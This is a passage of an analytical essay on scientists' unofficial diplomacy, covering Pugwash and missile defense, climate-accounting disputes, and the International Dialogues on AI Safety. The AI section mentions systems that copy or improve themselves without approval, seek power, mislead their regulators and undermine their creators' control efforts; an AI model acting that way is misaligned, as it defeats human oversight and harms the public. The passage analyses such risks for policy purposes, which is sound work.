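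Sachse, in *Patronage Impossible*, traces the final break with Eaton to a news agency report of 13 September 1960, which quoted him on the next session of "his 'Pugwash Scientists Conference'". The three American members of the committee wrote to the newspapers that scientists had started, planned and directed the conferences, and that Eaton would be only a guest in future. The committee had already decided to publish a history to correct the impression that he had founded them. Rotblat's account, published in 1962, attributed the conferences to the activism of scientists alone.

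The leaders applied the word "scientist" loosely. The official list of 22 participants for the first meeting included a Harvard law professor. It left out a twenty-third, the physicist Eric Burhop, who agreed to the omission because his left-wing politics might have harmed the conferences. When the committee discussed Eaton in June 1960, Skobeltsyn objected that its members also misdescribed the meetings by calling them conferences of scientists, which was not always strictly true. He was right, although he was not neutral, since Moscow thought highly of Eaton. Rabinowitch wanted to invite people like Anthony Buzzard, a retired admiral who had directed British naval intelligence. Henry Kissinger and Walt Rostow, neither of them a natural scientist, attended during the 1960s.

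The leaders therefore admitted non-scientists who had influence with a Western government and kept out those who might embarrass one. They partly disclosed this when they complained, in the letter to the newspapers, of Eaton's controversial political role. But defining the conferences as scientific let them exclude him and his humanists without arguing about whether he was right. Their restraint was not neutral either, because declining to endorse immediate disarmament put them nearer to Washington, which wanted gradual steps with inspection, than to Moscow.

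The hidden-conflict claim fits this episode well, but the committee's choice is harder to fault. Pugwash would probably have struggled to attract the American and British government advisers who began to attend in the early 1960s if Eaton had been its public face. When a Senate subcommittee reported in 1961 that communists had exploited the conferences, it focused mainly on Eaton, then on Russell, and less on the scientists.

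### Unequal ties to government

The Soviet authorities chose their participants for political reliability, briefed them before each conference and questioned them afterward. Topchiev and Skobeltsyn belonged to the Soviet elite and had direct links to the Kremlin. Rotblat and Rabinowitch were outsiders whom their own governments distrusted, but they could criticize those governments in public. Evangelista calls this the "paradox of state strength". A dictatorship that controlled its scientists also gave the ones it trusted direct access to its leaders, while Western scientists could speak more freely but had more trouble getting officials to listen. Khrushchev and others complained that Pugwash was all talk because the Americans who made decisions, and their scientific advisers, did not attend.

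The committee did not try to remove the inequality. Its Western members watched for Soviet manipulation, but they also knew that colleagues with access to the Kremlin were Pugwash's most valuable asset. They looked for Western participants from across the political spectrum, including some with government connections. As the historian Fabian Lüscher shows in the same volume, the Soviet members had to convince Westerners that they thought for themselves and still had influence in Moscow, while repeating the official peace policy faithfully enough to keep the Communist Party's support. They also needed Khrushchev's protection, because the Soviet Foreign Ministry preferred openly pro-communist organizations. Khrushchev overruled the ministry after the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded him that Pugwash was useful.

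The Chinese physicist Zhou Peiyuan attended the first meeting and several later ones, but his government stopped sending scientists after the Moscow conference of 1960 and did not resume until 1985. Zhou kept in touch with his foreign colleagues in the meantime.

Americans felt pressure from their government as well. President Kennedy had sent official greetings to the conferences, but in 1964 McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, declined to arrange one. Senior American participants took this as a warning. After the next conference, in Venice in 1965, the physicist Bernard Feld admitted to Rabinowitch that he had taken "much more of the 'establishment' attitude" than he normally would have, because he felt that many people in Washington were treating the meeting as a test. There is no sign that anyone had instructed Feld, but he still adjusted what he said to suit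 officials at home.

### Missile defense

The strongest case for Pugwash's influence concerns anti-ballistic missiles, which are designed to destroy incoming nuclear missiles. *Arms Control Physics* (von Hippel, 1989) recounts conversations in 1964 in which American scientists argued to Soviet colleagues that these interceptors would not work against a determined opponent and that deploying them would set off a new arms race. The Americans proposed a treaty to limit them.

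They argued that if one country builds defenses, its rival's cheapest response is to build enough warheads to overwhelm them, so both end up with larger arsenals. They also argued that defenses make a crisis more dangerous because they work best against a weakened enemy. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and can intercept 300. A country that strikes first gets 700 missiles through. If it waits and its rival's attack leaves it with only 300, the rival can intercept all of them. Each side therefore has a reason to attack first when war seems likely.

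At least two important Soviet participants were skeptical at first. The second part of the argument in particular would have been unfamiliar to them, because Soviet military planners still intended to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet delegation apparently rejected the American case. By later that year, after further informal meetings, he had become more sympathetic, according to two Americans who met him before and after. Rani re-examines Evangelista's evidence in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* and considers this the best-documented change of mind, although sources on the man's views vary. Most of the persuasion seems to have happened in the smaller meetings, which were possible because the conferences had introduced the scientists to one another at a time when they had almost no other opportunity to discuss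 nuclear policy.

At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist openly supported limits on missile defenses, and a military official in the same delegation opposed them. Their disagreement attracted the attention of political leaders in Moscow. That December, Soviet government officials attended a meeting of a Soviet-American disarmament study group that had grown out of Pugwash. The contrast with the seismologists at Geneva in 1959 favors the shared-norms claim.

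But the scientists had not agreed by leaving interests out of the discussion. Even the Americans still disagreed about whether an effective defense was possible, with Hans Bethe and Edward Teller on opposite sides. This is one reason Evangelista denies that Pugwash was an epistemic community in Haas's sense. The Americans' argument to their Soviet colleagues was largely about how two rivals would react to each other, and they made it from the Soviet point of view. Rani thinks this was more persuasive than anything Soviet scientists could have read in American journals, where authors wrote about American interests. She also thinks the Soviets trusted these Americans to be sincere, as they would not have trusted officials. The scientists' common background may have helped create that trust, but they used the trust to discuss national security directly.

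The Soviet government came to endorse the strategic case for limits on missile defenses, both in public and in private talks with the Americans. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed each country only two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field, and two years later the countries reduced this to one. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

It is much harder to show that the scientists caused the change. Evangelista argues that they had a significant influence. They had access to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to his prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, and to the officials responsible for arms control, and the leaders learned the argument in the years when the scientists were making it. Von Hippel credits two senior scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, with helping to persuade their government. However, historians have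 found very little record of scientists making the argument directly to the leaders, perhaps because Soviet policymaking was secretive.

The leaders could also have heard the argument from American officials. In *Talks about banning anti-ballistic missile systems*, the physicist Murray Gell-Mann recalled in 1997 that the chemists George Kistiakowsky and Paul Doty and the economist Carl Kaysen had talked to senior officials, and that the idea "caught hold a little bit in both governments". Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, then raised it with Kosygin at the 1967 summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. In Gell-Mann's account, the escalation of the Vietnam War and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed an agreement, though he misremembered the year of the summit as 1965.

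Rani considers two explanations about equally likely. Soviet leaders may have concluded that missile defenses would never work well, in which case they gave up little for a treaty they wanted anyway. Or they may still have had hopes for the technology, as Evangelista believes, and then the scientists' warnings about stability could have been decisive. Rani rates the evidence that Pugwash changed the government's position as weak but still counts the treaty as a big win for track II diplomacy, which seems generous given that she finds the first explanation just as likely. She also picked the case because it was a likely success, so it shows what such meetings might achieve at their best, not what they usually achieve. The case doesn't support the idea that unofficial meetings produce new proposals, since the Americans had worked out their argument before they presented it.

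Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) are similarly cautious in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, judging that Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion in which governments made policy and may have influenced policy directly. Participants were more confident. In its newsletter, Pugwash (1976) listed the missile treaty among its contributions to arms control. Pugwash (1964) had earlier claimed there was "little doubt" that its discussions had inspired a Soviet disarmament proposal at the United Nations, and pointed to similarities between ideas at its conferences and at the official talks. But the scientists could equally have been following the diplomats.

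### The German question

In August 1961 East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, and the Soviet Union resumed nuclear tests soon afterward. When the scientists met in Stowe, Vermont, that September, the tests "cast a deep shadow over the gathering", as Rotblat later wrote. Because of the confrontation over Germany, NATO countries restricted travel by East German scientists, and none could come to the London conference of 1962. The restrictions applied to them as East Germans, even if the organizers regarded them as representing only themselves.

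In *Confronting the German Problem*, Kraft identifies the London conference as a turning point in relations between the East and West German participants. The East Germans, who were shut out of the meeting, began a dialogue with their West German colleagues, including letters between Max Steenbeck in the East and Gerd Burkhardt in the West. These exchanges helped create a Pugwash study group on European security, which discussed a nuclear-free zone in central Europe and the withdrawal of the superpowers' forces from the region. The Germans who took part were discussing the future of their own divided country. Evangelista observes that a physicist's expertise was less useful on such questions than on verification or missile defense.

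## Climate accounting: development rights inside a method

Climate researchers often have to calculate each country's contribution to global warming. Governments care about the result because it affects development rights, including which countries must cut emissions and which may keep burning coal to grow. Two disputes, one in the early 1990s and one in 2014, show how a calculation can imply a position on those rights.

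In the early 1990s research organizations argued in print, and in 2014 more than a hundred governments edited a scientific summary line by line. Neither dispute arose in a dialogue between two rivals, so they provide little evidence of how scientists from hostile states behave in a room together. They are useful here because the calculations were public and anyone could redo them.

### Who gets credit for the oceans and forests

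Only part of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the atmosphere. Oceans, plants and soils, which climate scientists call sinks, absorb the rest. According to *Carbon sinks and responsibility indices*, part of a United Nations University book, people were releasing about 7 billion tonnes of carbon a year around 1990, and slightly less than half of it stayed in the atmosphere. To work out a country's net contribution, an analyst has to decide whose emissions the sinks absorbed.

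In 1990 the World Resources Institute, a Washington research organization, ranked countries by their net greenhouse emissions in *World Resources 1990-91*, a handbook of data on 146 countries. The ranking attributed nearly half of the problem to developing countries, which surprised many people because rich countries burned most of the fossil fuel. Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment in New Delhi replied in 1991 with *Global Warming in an Unequal World: A Case of Environmental Colonialism*. Agarwal told a reporter that "the exercise of blaming developing countries has already begun", according to Green Left's *Greenhouse* (1991).

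The Indian magazine *Down To Earth*, which sided with Agarwal and Narain, explained the dispute when it printed excerpts from *Debate renewed on blame for global warming*, a set of expert commentaries by Jodha, Brookfield and colleagues. The Washington institute had credited the sinks to countries in proportion to their emissions, so the biggest polluter got the biggest credit. Agarwal and Narain considered the sinks a common heritage and credited them in proportion to population.

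Suppose two countries emit 100 units each. One has 100 people and the other has 400, and nature absorbs 100 of the 200 units.

| | Smaller country | Larger country |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 100 | 400 |
| Emissions | 100 | 100 |
| Credit by share of emissions | 50 | 50 |
| Net emissions | 50 | 50 |
| Credit by share of population | 20 | 80 |
| Net emissions | 80 | 20 |

Both methods start from the same measurements and leave the same 100 units in the air. But they give different answers about who put them there, and the difference comes entirely from the rule for dividing the credit. For any one gas, the two rules are:

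- Credit by emissions: net = emissions × (1 − amount absorbed ÷ world emissions)
- Credit by population: net = emissions − amount absorbed × share of world population

In the first formula, the part in brackets is the same for every country (one half here). Each country's share of the net total therefore equals its share of emissions before sinks are counted, and the credit doesn't change the ranking. The population rule changes the ranking and can turn a debtor country into a creditor. If the larger country emitted only 60 units, its credit of 80 would leave it with 20 to spare. Agarwal and Narain proposed that countries above their quota could trade with countries below it, so under their rule the smaller country might have to pay the larger one.

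N. S. Jodha, an economist in Kathmandu who was sympathetic to the Indian reply, compared the two sets of results. In Jodha (1992), the population rule raised the American share of net emissions from 17 to 27.4 percent and cut China's from 6.4 to 0.57 percent. The share of all developed countries rose from 52.6 to 67 percent. Agarwal and Narain also thought the institute had used poor data on deforestation, and their corrections raised the developed countries' share further, to 78.5 percent. The change of rule therefore added about 14 percentage points and the change of data about 12. Better satellite images could have settled the argument over deforestation, but not the argument over how countries should share credit for the carbon the sea absorbs.

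The institute's rule of crediting by emissions is reasonable as an account of whose gas is in the atmosphere. Carbon dioxide mixes through the air, and a tree is as likely to take up a molecule from Ohio as one from Bihar, so roughly the same fraction of everyone's emissions stays in the atmosphere. Crediting by population instead measures who has used more than a fair share. The institute conflated the two when it wrote that "responsibility for greenhouse emissions is spread widely around the world", since "responsibility" can mean having caused something or owing something for it.

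Ahuja (1992), in *Estimating national contributions of greenhouse gas emissions*, made a similar point about the whole controversy. He listed four questions to answer before countries could agree: who caused the problem, how much each country may emit, who has the resources to act, and where the best opportunities for projects are. He thought that confusing them caused needless controversy. The questions are separate, but separating them would not have ended this dispute, because the two sides also disagreed about how much each country should be allowed to emit.

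The geographer Harold Brookfield called the population rule the "basic flaw" in the Indian argument, since population size has nothing to do with the natural sinks. He also noticed that the rule would increasingly favor developing countries because their populations were growing faster. If the larger country in the example doubled its population to 800, its net emissions would fall from 20 to about 11 without any change in what it burned. Though he rejected the calculation, Brookfield accepted the political conclusion and thought it just that the real burden of control should fall on rich countries for the time being.

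*Carbon sinks and responsibility indices* recommends another option, leaving out both sinks and deforestation, because nobody can establish what the landscape was like before people changed it. It cites an estimate that half of human deforestation had happened by 1850 and three quarters by 1915, so an index that starts with recent data penalizes countries that cleared their forests late. Scientists also could not account for 1.6 billion tonnes of the carbon absorbed each year. If northern forests were absorbing it, as many suspected, northern countries could ask for a credit, and southern countries could reply that those forests had once been much larger.

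The recommendation has sound scientific reasons behind it, but it would also benefit some countries. Clearing land released about 1.6 of the 7 billion tonnes, much of it in tropical developing countries, and the index would no longer count any of it.

### Rice paddies and cars

Agarwal and Narain also objected to adding up all emissions as if they were alike. They distinguished the "survival emissions" of the poor, such as methane from rice fields and cattle, from the "luxury emissions" of the rich. A molecule of methane warms the planet equally whether it came from a subsistence farmer's paddy or a gas company's leaking pipe, so people have to decide whether the distinction matters and cannot settle it by measurement.

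Methane raises a further problem because it traps far more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide but disappears from the air much sooner, after about a decade on average. To add the two gases together, an analyst must choose a period over which to count the warming. In *The basics of greenhouse gas indices*, Smith calculated that the world's methane emissions in 1990 had 86 percent of the warming effect of that year's carbon dioxide emissions at the moment of release. Over 100 years the figure was 16 percent, leaving aside methane's indirect chemical effects. He wrote that the choice of period was "not simply a technical question", because it depends on how much people care about later generations.

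The choice affects developing countries in particular because farming produces a larger part of their emissions. *Two-nation, one-pollutant model*, from the same book, compares the United States with India:

| What the analyst counts | United States compared with India |
|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide and methane, warming at the moment of release | 3 times |
| Carbon dioxide and methane, warming over 500 years | about 6 times |
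| Carbon dioxide alone | 8 times |
| Carbon dioxide alone, per person | 27 times |
| Carbon dioxide since 1950, per person | 55 times |

All five figures are defensible, and they use the same kind of national emissions data from 1986 and 1987. American negotiators tended to favor counting methane, which was also the more scientifically complete approach. Listeners could not have told which reason motivated them, and the negotiators may not have known themselves. Smith argued that every analyst has to choose weights, since counting only carbon dioxide gives methane a weight of zero. He thought it better to choose the weights openly and defend them.

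A quota by population doesn't really separate survival emissions from luxury emissions either. It compares national totals, so a rich family's cars in Delhi count against the same allowance as a poor family's buffalo. India's average emissions per person were low because most Indians were poor, and the rich family benefited from that low average. Agarwal and Narain had exposed one political choice inside a method and replaced it with another, although they stated theirs and gave reasons for it.

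### A dispute that surfaced through recalculation

The institute's ranking listed countries and percentages, without showing that another rule would nearly remove China from the list. This masked the disagreement, which came to light because outsiders who disliked the result recalculated the figures. *A reappraisal of WRI's estimates of greenhouse gas emissions* (Pachauri, Gupta and Mehra, 1992), another Indian recalculation, also faulted the treatment of sinks.

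It is harder to say whether the institute meant to hide anything. The French economist Daniel Thery accused its experts of knowing that their index was scientifically weaker than an available alternative, and of liking figures that made everyone look responsible, but he was an opponent interpreting their motives. The Chinese geographer Zhao Songqiao accepted the distinction between survival and luxury but thought "environmental colonialism" too strong a term. He wrote that the institute had probably just overemphasized deforestation and most likely did mean its talk of one world. A familiar way of working could have led the institute to the same index without any plan to shift the blame, as with the planners Li studied in Indonesia.

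Unlike the seismologists in Geneva in 1959, the commentators did not simply divide by nationality. Thery, from a rich country, wanted the institute to drop its index, while the strongest reservation about the Indian authors' language came from China, which stood to gain a great deal from their method. The commentators were few and invited, and none was negotiating anything, but they could discuss one another's methods on their merits, which gives the shared-norms claim some support. Thery also raised an objection that anyone could check. The index could not handle years when atmospheric methane fell, as it had from 1974 to 1978, so it was partly measuring natural fluctuations.

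The critics could redo the institute's calculation because it had published its figures and they could work out its rule. Jodha warned that scientists from poorer countries could take little part in the debate without the data and methods available in richer ones. A track II dialogue that keeps its discussions confidential and publishes only a threshold or a ranking would give outsiders much less to work with. The people most likely to object may also be absent from the dialogue. Two rival powers could agree on a method that suits both and burdens a third country, and neither would have any reason to redo the calculation.

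### The figures that governments removed in 2014

By 2014 the dispute over who had caused how much warming had moved into the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988 with the World Meteorological Organization. Hundreds of scientists assess published research for the IPCC, which does none of its own, and write long reports, each with a short summary for policymakers. Governments accept the long report as a whole but approve the summary line by line. The scientists attend the approval session and can refuse wording that contradicts their report.

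In Associated Press' *UN climate report balances science and politics* (2014), the climate scientist Chris Field compared this to a pair of valves. Scientists can move findings into or out of the summary, but governments can only take them out. In his view, this helps explain why IPCC findings sound so cautious.

In April 2014, representatives of 107 countries met in Berlin to approve the summary of a report on ways to limit emissions. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) describes arguments over the text from its first pages. One passage called climate change a problem of the "global commons", a resource that everyone shares and nobody owns. The United States said people might not understand the term, and several countries suggested versions without it. Saudi Arabia wanted to mention "differentiated responsibilities", the principle that countries owe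 different amounts of effort. An author replied that the commons had a standard definition in social science. He was correct, but a country that accepts that the atmosphere is a commons is closer to accepting that others have a claim on it, as Agarwal and Narain had argued about the sinks.

While revising the draft in response to comments, the authors had already removed a paragraph on international cooperation that dealt with sharing the effort fairly. The governments also added a sentence saying that the report assesses options but recommends none of them. Saudi Arabia and China pressed for this sentence, while Switzerland, Tanzania and Norway thought it superfluous. The international scientific reports on AI have a similar scope rule.

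The worst dispute was over figures and text that grouped countries by income. According to *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics in the latest summary* (Pidcock, 2014), this material showed that the most industrialized countries had contributed most to emissions since the industrial revolution. In the previous decade, however, their emissions had leveled off, while those of upper-middle-income countries, including China, had grown rapidly.

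A hypothetical example shows why nobody liked this. Suppose a rich country emits 100 units a year for 50 years, while a poorer one emits 20 a year for 40 years and then 100 a year for the last ten. The rich country produced 74 percent of their combined emissions. Over the last ten years, the two emitted the same amount. The entire increase in yearly emissions came from the poorer country. A negotiator could use each of these facts to argue a different case.

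The categories mattered as much as the numbers. The 1992 climate treaty treats developed and developing countries separately, and the Congressional Research Service's *Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2010) called this distinction a pivotal issue in American climate policy. The treaty put countries on fixed lists, but a country's income group changes as it gets richer. Sorting emissions by income therefore suggested that countries such as China no longer belonged in the category that exempted them from binding cuts. Some governments also objected, partly on scientific grounds, that countries with similar incomes differ in energy efficiency and much else.

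The delegates ran out of time and removed the material. It stayed in the full report and in the longer Technical Summary. In the philosophy magazine tpm (2014), the one philosopher still involved in the drafting described the Technical Summary as the more reliable of the two summaries. People who had been in Berlin or who read the longer documents could tell that the disagreement had been set aside, but a minister who read only the 33-page summary would not have known there had been one.

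### What the deletion meant to the report's own authors

Several of the scientists were angry. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist and one of the coordinating authors, wrote that governments had treated any text inconsistent with their negotiating positions as unacceptable. Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the working group, said the approved summary was still scientifically credible because the authors had kept it consistent with the report.

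In July 2014 *Science* published articles by two other groups. According to Pidcock, David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi stressed that a few countries could block findings that many scientists considered robust after years of work and review. They saw little prospect of improvement. Victor told National Geographic (2014) that intergovernmental bodies that need consensus are "very bad at handling politically difficult topics" and that he saw no way to fix this. The article suggested looking to individual governments and national assessments instead.

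Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha (2014), in *Political implications of data presentation*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They thought complaints about government interference oversimplified what had happened. According to the Stockholm Environment Institute's account of the article, approval gives governments a degree of ownership, and protecting the scientists from governments would probably make the summary less relevant to policy. They wanted scientists and governments to talk earlier and more often about how to present politically sensitive data.

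Both groups accepted that nobody could separate the science from the politics on this subject, and neither disputed the emissions data. If the scientists' agreement had merely hidden a quarrel over the facts, they would probably have argued about the numbers when the deletion happened. Instead they argued about what governments should be allowed to do with them. This supports the shared-norms claim for the data, but not for the decision to group countries by income, since other groupings were available and each would have helped somebody in the negotiations. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* quotes Edenhofer as saying that the real difficulty was the entanglement of facts and values, not the IPCC's procedures.

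Victor's group was probably right that earlier talks would not have saved the figures, because the governments were preparing to negotiate a new climate agreement in Paris the following year and understood what the figures implied. But as Dubash and his colleagues pointed out, a government that has approved a summary line by line cannot easily disown what is left. The Geneva experts of 1958 had no such commitment from Washington. The drawback of approval is that the most contested findings may be missing. Scientists in a track II dialogue avoid this problem, but they also get no commitment from governments.

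In December 2015 governments reached an agreement in Paris. It let each country set its own target, and it used the words "developed" and "developing" without listing which countries were which.

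## The International Dialogues on AI Safety, 2023 to 2026

In October 2023 four senior computer scientists brought colleagues from China, North America and Europe to Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. The four were Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Nineteen people signed a joint statement on the risks of advanced AI. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release from Russell's research center, CHAI, contains the statement in English and Chinese.

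This was the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Later dialogues took place in Beijing in March 2024, Venice in September 2024, Shanghai in July 2025 and London in April 2026. The participants published a statement after each one, so outsiders can compare what they agreed on at each meeting and, in some cases, how the wording differs from one language to the other.

The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that began as a project of the American research group FAR.AI and takes no money from corporate AI labs, organizes the dialogues. Fynn Heide, who co-founded and runs the forum, also co-wrote the 2023 guide that advised organizers to steer participants toward questions they can agree on, so the series is close to a trial of that advice.

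A dialogue lasts two to four days. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the scientists in Beijing spent the first day discussing research agendas and possible regulation, and ended it with a statement. On the second day they presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and company heads, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm". The organizers wrote in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* that the participants in Venice developed their statement in the first half of the event and then showed it to policy experts, including former heads of state.

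The signatories therefore finish their text before they hear from most of the people who would have to carry it out. This spares them the line-by-line bargaining that removed the income figures from the climate summary in 2014, but it leaves them little time, whereas the Geneva experts of 1958 had more than seven weeks. The Venice statement runs to several pages, so someone probably drafted much of it beforehand.

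### Who signs and whom they answer to

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists the signatories of the first four statements: 19 at Ditchley, 24 in Beijing, and 32 each in Venice and Shanghai. Seven people signed all four: the four founders, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Heide, and Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, signed the Beijing, Venice, and Shanghai statements.

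Most signatories are academics, but company staff have also signed. The chief executive of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer of large AI models, signed in Beijing, as did the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Sam Bowman, a researcher at the American company Anthropic, signed in Venice and Shanghai. Dan Hendrycks, who signed in Shanghai, was an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI. None of the four lists names OpenAI, Google or Meta as a signatory's employer.

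Some signatories are close to governments. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The Shanghai list includes two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research academy. An official of Singapore's media and technology regulator signed in Venice. Slashdot's *AI Pioneers Call for Protections Against 'Catastrophic Risks'*, which excerpts a New York Times report, reports that some of the Chinese research institutions represented in Venice were state-funded and advised the government. The lists include no serving American official.

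This resembles the inequality at Pugwash, where the Soviet members had better access to their leaders and less freedom to criticize them. Fu's signature is fairly good evidence that the text was acceptable in Beijing, but Bengio's is almost no evidence of Washington's view. The Financial Times article *Chinese and western scientists identify 'red lines' on AI risks* described Chinese officials' attendance at the 2024 meeting as a signal of "tacit official endorsement".

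Gardels argued in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* that only "disinterested scientists" with inside knowledge of the technology could counter the companies and security officials who are speeding it up. He co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting and whose president signed the statement. "Disinterested" fits some of the professors but not the head of a company that would have to register its models. That executive may have signed out of worry, against his commercial interest, or because he expected nobody to enforce the text.

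### Red lines

At Ditchley the scientists asked governments to make developers register any AI model above "a certain capability threshold", including open-source copies, and to require independent audits. They also wanted "clear red lines" that would trigger the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one. They did not specify the red lines or the threshold. The only firm number they gave was for funding. They asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and nonprofit work in at least the same proportion.

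In Beijing they drew five red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out AI systems that would:

- copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and assistance;
- "unduly increase" their own power and influence;
- breach the treaties against biological and chemical weapons, or "substantially increase the ability of actors" to design weapons of mass destruction;
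- autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they could or would cross another line.

The list is much more specific than the Ditchley text, but several of its lines depend on undefined words such as "substantially" and "unduly". Researchers can partly measure "substantially" by giving one group of novices an AI model and another only the internet, setting both a harmless task that resembles part of making a weapon, and comparing the results. If 2 percent of the internet group succeed and 4 percent of the AI group do, the model has doubled the success rate but helped only two more people in a hundred. Scientists from both countries could accept those figures and still disagree about whether the increase was substantial, much as the seismologists of 1958 could calculate what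 a network would detect but not how much risk of cheating to accept. "Unduly" is even harder to measure because it has no agreed unit.

"Actors" is also ambiguous. Read literally, it includes the weapons laboratories of the United States and China, both nuclear powers, and the signatories did not say whether they meant to stop those laboratories from using AI. The line on cyberattacks covers only autonomous ones, so a state could order an AI-assisted attack on a rival's power grid without crossing it, as long as a person directed the operation. All five lines describe what a system may do and leave out the people who use it. One signatory, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has written with Guan and other colleagues about red lines that also constrain "related AI actors".

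The boldest proposal in the Beijing text would give countries access to global markets only if their domestic rules met global standards, "as determined by an international audit". In effect, foreign auditors would judge American and Chinese law. The signatories did not say who would write the standards, appoint the auditors or hear an appeal.

They also wanted to stop the spread of the most dangerous technologies "while ensuring broad access to the benefits". An American official could cite the first half of that sentence to defend the controls on exporting advanced chips to China, and a Chinese official could cite the second half to oppose them. The statement does not mention the controls. Such wording can mask a disagreement, although no one appears to have used it that way so far.

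### A separate area for safety

The Venice participants turned to enforcement in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). Under the procedure they set out, a developer would test each model against early-warning thresholds set somewhat below the red lines. A model under the thresholds would need only limited testing. For a model above them, the developer would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument that would persuade other scientists that the design is safe. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it. Monitoring would continue afterward.

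National AI authorities would also agree on how to report incidents and what to do in an emergency. Hadfield explained the need for this to The New York Times by asking "who are you going to call?" if researchers found models starting to improve themselves.

Most of these steps name someone who must act, which makes the Venice text clearer than the Beijing one. The thresholds still have no values, and the signatories did not say how confident a "high-confidence" safety case must be. The target for research funds changed from "a third of AI research and development" in the wording that Gardels printed, apparently an earlier draft, to the vaguer "a significant fraction" in the final version. The requirement for evidence became more precise. The draft asked developers to show transparently that the probability of harm was low, and the final version requires a quantitative analysis. The signatories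 may have found it easier to agree on how to prove that a system is safe than on how much anyone should pay, though a single revision is weak evidence of this.

In the sentence most relevant to the claim that technical framing hides conflict, the signatories asked states to "carve out AI safety" as a field for academic and technical cooperation, distinct from the wider strategic competition over AI capabilities. This is technical framing, but the signatories named the competition they were leaving out, so they set the disagreement aside without hiding it.

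The two subjects are hard to keep apart, however. The same statement suggests that states might eventually check one another's claims with "hardware-enabled mechanisms on AI chips", meaning features built into a chip that could show what someone is using it for. American companies design most advanced AI chips, and Washington restricts their sale to China, so the proposal depends on a dispute that the signatories had set aside. Before letting such a mechanism into their data centers, Chinese officials would want to know who controlled it and what would happen to their supply of chips if they refused.

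### Deceptive systems and malicious users

In Shanghai the scientists discussed AI systems that deceive the people who run them. They stated that some existing systems show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts" and gave examples. The shared-norms claim is strongest on questions like this, because laboratories in Shanghai and California can run the same test on the same model. The organizers' summary requests safety evaluations and monitoring, an international body to coordinate "Global Verifiable Red Lines", and systems designed to be safe from the start. "Verifiable" is an improvement on the Beijing wording, "unduly", which an inspector could not have checked. But the summary does not specify who would verify the lines, or in whose data centers.

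Participants met at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026 and wrote a statement about people who misuse AI. Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Zhang founded, published the text in English and Chinese in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). The signatories predicted that non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and they expected biological misuse to follow more slowly.

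The London statement is the most practical of the five. The signatories asked for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other genetic material, identity checks for users of the most capable hacking models, and the removal of dangerous biological knowledge from training data. They wanted governments and developers to agree on capability levels that would trigger testing and, if necessary, a delay in release. A "legal compact" would make this binding, but they did not say whether its parties would be states, or a state and its own companies.

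They also proposed that developers give "validated defenders" early access to powerful models, so that hospitals, banks and power companies could repair their systems before attackers got the same tools. The statement leaves open whether a Chinese power company would count as a validated defender if an American company built the model. Including it would mean the developer was helping to protect a rival's power grid, while excluding it would leave that grid exposed for longer.

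The text does not mention cyberattacks by either state, even though the signatories described the dangerous capabilities as "previously concentrated in states". The Beijing line on weapons of mass destruction had applied to "actors" in general, but two years later the scientists limited the main subject of their statement to non-state actors. Xiao recommended this category as the easiest place for Washington and Beijing to start.

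### One Chinese word for safety and security

English-speaking researchers usually distinguish AI safety, which is about accidents and systems that escape control, from security, which is about attackers. Chinese has one common word for both, *anquan* (安全), and official translators have rendered it in different ways. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), published by China's cybersecurity standards committee, uses "safety" in its English title. CAICT's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), from a group of institutions led by the state academy, uses both words. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* uses "security" where it says that states should "put equal emphasis on development and security".

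Context usually makes the meaning of *anquan* clear. The English Ditchley text calls for auditors to check "information security and model safety". The Chinese uses *anquan* for both, but the word before it shows which is meant. The meaning is less clear in the Venice request to keep AI safety separate from strategic competition. An English reader will probably think of research on keeping AI systems under control. A Chinese reader could also take the phrase to include protecting the country from AI-enabled threats by its rivals, which is part of that competition.

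Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2024) includes the full Chinese version, which keeps the contrast with strategic competition. The news summary above it says only that states should make AI safety a core area of academic and technical cooperation, so someone who read only the summary would not learn that the scientists had set anything aside.

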